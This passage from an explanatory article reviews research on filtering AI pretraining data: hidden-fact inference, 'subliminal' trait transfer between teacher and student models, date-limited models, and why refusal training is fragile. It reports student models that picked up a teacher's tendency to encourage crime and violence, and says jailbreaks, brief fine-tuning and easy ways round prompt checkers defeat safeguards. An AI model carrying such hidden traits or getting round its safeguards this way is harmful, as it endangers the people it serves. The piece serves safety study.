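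One distance puts the hidden city on a circle around a known city. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. The researchers added small errors to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not find the hidden city just by recognising a distance or picking a near neighbour.

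They then asked the model directly what City 50337 was. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use the answer, for instance to choose a typical local food over foods from neighbouring countries. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in a prompt, and didn't let the model reason in writing, it essentially failed. So it had probably combined the clues during training, where nobody could read the reasoning.

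In another experiment, researchers trained models on the results of single coin tosses and tested whether they could distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. No single toss can show the difference, and a statistician would need at least 122 tosses to be 90% confident. The models were often wrong about the exact figure, but for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the right coin.

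These results are a weaker argument against filtering than they first appear. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, whereas a filtered model would not have been trained on text about a weapon. In a different task, models inferred rules like "add 883" from pairs of numbers, which is closer to discovery, but the rules were very simple. Treutlein and colleagues also wrote thousands of examples about each hidden fact, while real clues would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable than either.

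### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers often train one model on the output of another, for example to make a cheaper copy. This can pass on traits unrelated to the content of that output. EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* describes an experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, first published in 2025. They made GPT-4.1 prefer owls and had it produce lists of numbers, then trained a "student" copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student trained on numbers from a model with no favourite. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such students also mention owls when answering everyday questions.

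Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*. It could also transmit worse traits. Student models trained on numbers from a badly behaved teacher model encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model. A model with two weights, a and b, shows why this could matter. Suppose its fondness for owls equals a, the number it produces equals a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so the number it produces also rises to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to produce the number 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for owls, although its training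 data contained only numbers. In a network with a different starting point, the weight that controls owls might have no effect on numbers, or the opposite effect.

Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's weights alone and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when this instruction was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when it was left out, compared with an original rate of 8.9%.

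*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts part of this. It reports subliminal learning without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. Its models had only been pretrained, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) still finds a weaker connection between different models, so a shared starting point probably strengthens the effect even if it isn't essential.

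Subliminal learning can also pass on some skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count the letters in words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student got better at counting letters, while a student trained on answers from an ordinary copy of the model stayed at 26.6%.

A filter that looks for a subject can't catch any of this, because the text doesn't mention the subject. But the danger to a carefully filtered model is probably small. It would arise only if designers trained the model on text from another model that had the unwanted knowledge, and that other model would normally have gone through a different pretraining run. Nobody has shown that detailed scientific knowledge can pass between models in this way. For now, subliminal learning gives designers more reason to check where training text came from than to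 stop filtering it.

### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers filter by date instead of subject. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918 and lists other date-limited models, including the Ranke-4B group, whose cut-offs range from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies a date cut-off to classical Chinese.

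Economists also test forecasts using models that have a separate version for each recent year. A test of whether a model could have predicted the 2008 financial crisis is fair only if the version used was trained entirely on text from before the crisis.

Luo and colleagues report that their model understands language reasonably well even though its training data is small and old-fashioned. To test whether its knowledge stops at 1913, they compiled a set of 2,344 dated events. Researchers usually check a cut-off by measuring a model's surprisal at descriptions of events, which should rise for events after that date. Differences in style and vocabulary in later text can also raise surprisal, so they compare the rise with that of a modern model trained on text about events from both periods.

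These models are worse at predicting text written after their cut-off. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites research from 2021 showing that making a model larger doesn't fix this alone, and another study which found that further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance. A cut-off date is therefore quite an effective limit on what a model knows about later events. Testing a model on a list of events mostly measures whether it has read about them, so it is a poor test of whether the model could make a later discovery.

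A date is also easier to define than a dangerous subject, but a date filter can still let modern text through. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a library catalogue may give the wrong year. Fine-tuning can also add modern knowledge, because present-day people or models usually write the example conversations. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only words from their historical sources in the example answers. The main drawback of a cut-off is that it removes nearly everything people have written since, useful or not. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens, about a tenth of what each *Deep Ignorance* model trained on.

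### Limits that leave the ability in place

Most developers rely on *refusal training*, which teaches a pretrained model to decline dangerous requests. It is much cheaper than a new pretraining run, and developers can repeat it when they discover a new problem. It can also teach the model to tell requests apart, so that it explains how a disease spreads but declines to help someone spread it.

Training a model to refuse certain requests doesn't remove the knowledge from its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of its experiment, EleutherAI argues that the many known *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, show how fragile this training is. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the usual protections. Companies that keep their weights private can add separate programs to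 check prompts and answers, but Rathi and Radford note that attackers have found easy ways around these too.

Some researchers have worried that filtering would make refusal harder, because a model has to recognise a dangerous subject to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

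Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is a crude test. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one field and answer questions about the other.

Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text with toxic material removed, and found that these models did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn a scientific fact, but can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge.

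Restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, keeps an ability available to people who have a good use for it. But the developer has to decide whom to trust, and everyone else loses the benefit, including people who would have used it to repair their own software. The protection also depends on keeping the weights secret, so it doesn't work for an open-weight model and would fail if somebody stole the weights.

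Developers can combine these limits. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a complete one to approved users. The developer would not have to pretrain twice, because most of filtering's effect comes early in training. Training the public model further on the removed text would restore much of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing information, which would make the model's ability to use what it reads an advantage.

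It is hard to tell how much developers already filter their training data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and partly because of copyright. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for an open-weight model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information before pretraining, then doing separate safety training. It leaves filters for individual dangers to future work.

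### Skills made of ordinary parts

The subjects in these experiments suit filtering because much of the knowledge is specialised. A fact about a rare virus may appear in only a few thousand papers, and a model trained without them can still write good English. Filtering is less suited to knowledge of how to attack software, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to fix it. A thief who exploits an online shop by ordering −3 shirts needs to know what happens when a program multiplies a price by a negative number, and so does the programmer who repairs the flaw.

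A developer could delete every security textbook and every report of an old vulnerability from the training data. The model would lose some known tricks and the names of common faults, but it would keep the general programming skills needed to build an exploit. Removing those skills would mean removing the model's ability to program, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

Rathi and Radford describe a related problem. Their filter looks for text about medicine, but they want to remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine, and some of it may not mention medicine. They suggest measuring how much each passage contributes to an ability and filtering on that. This would find passages that a topic filter misses, but for a skill like attacking software, most of them might be text the developer wants to keep. Chen and colleagues have the same difficulty with general scientific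 knowledge, which is useful to both honest chemists and poisoners. They say it is an open question how precisely a filter can separate the two uses.

A developer also has to choose what to filter before the model exists, whereas refusal training and access restrictions can be added after finding out what the model can do. If the choice turns out to be wrong, correcting it properly requires another pretraining run.
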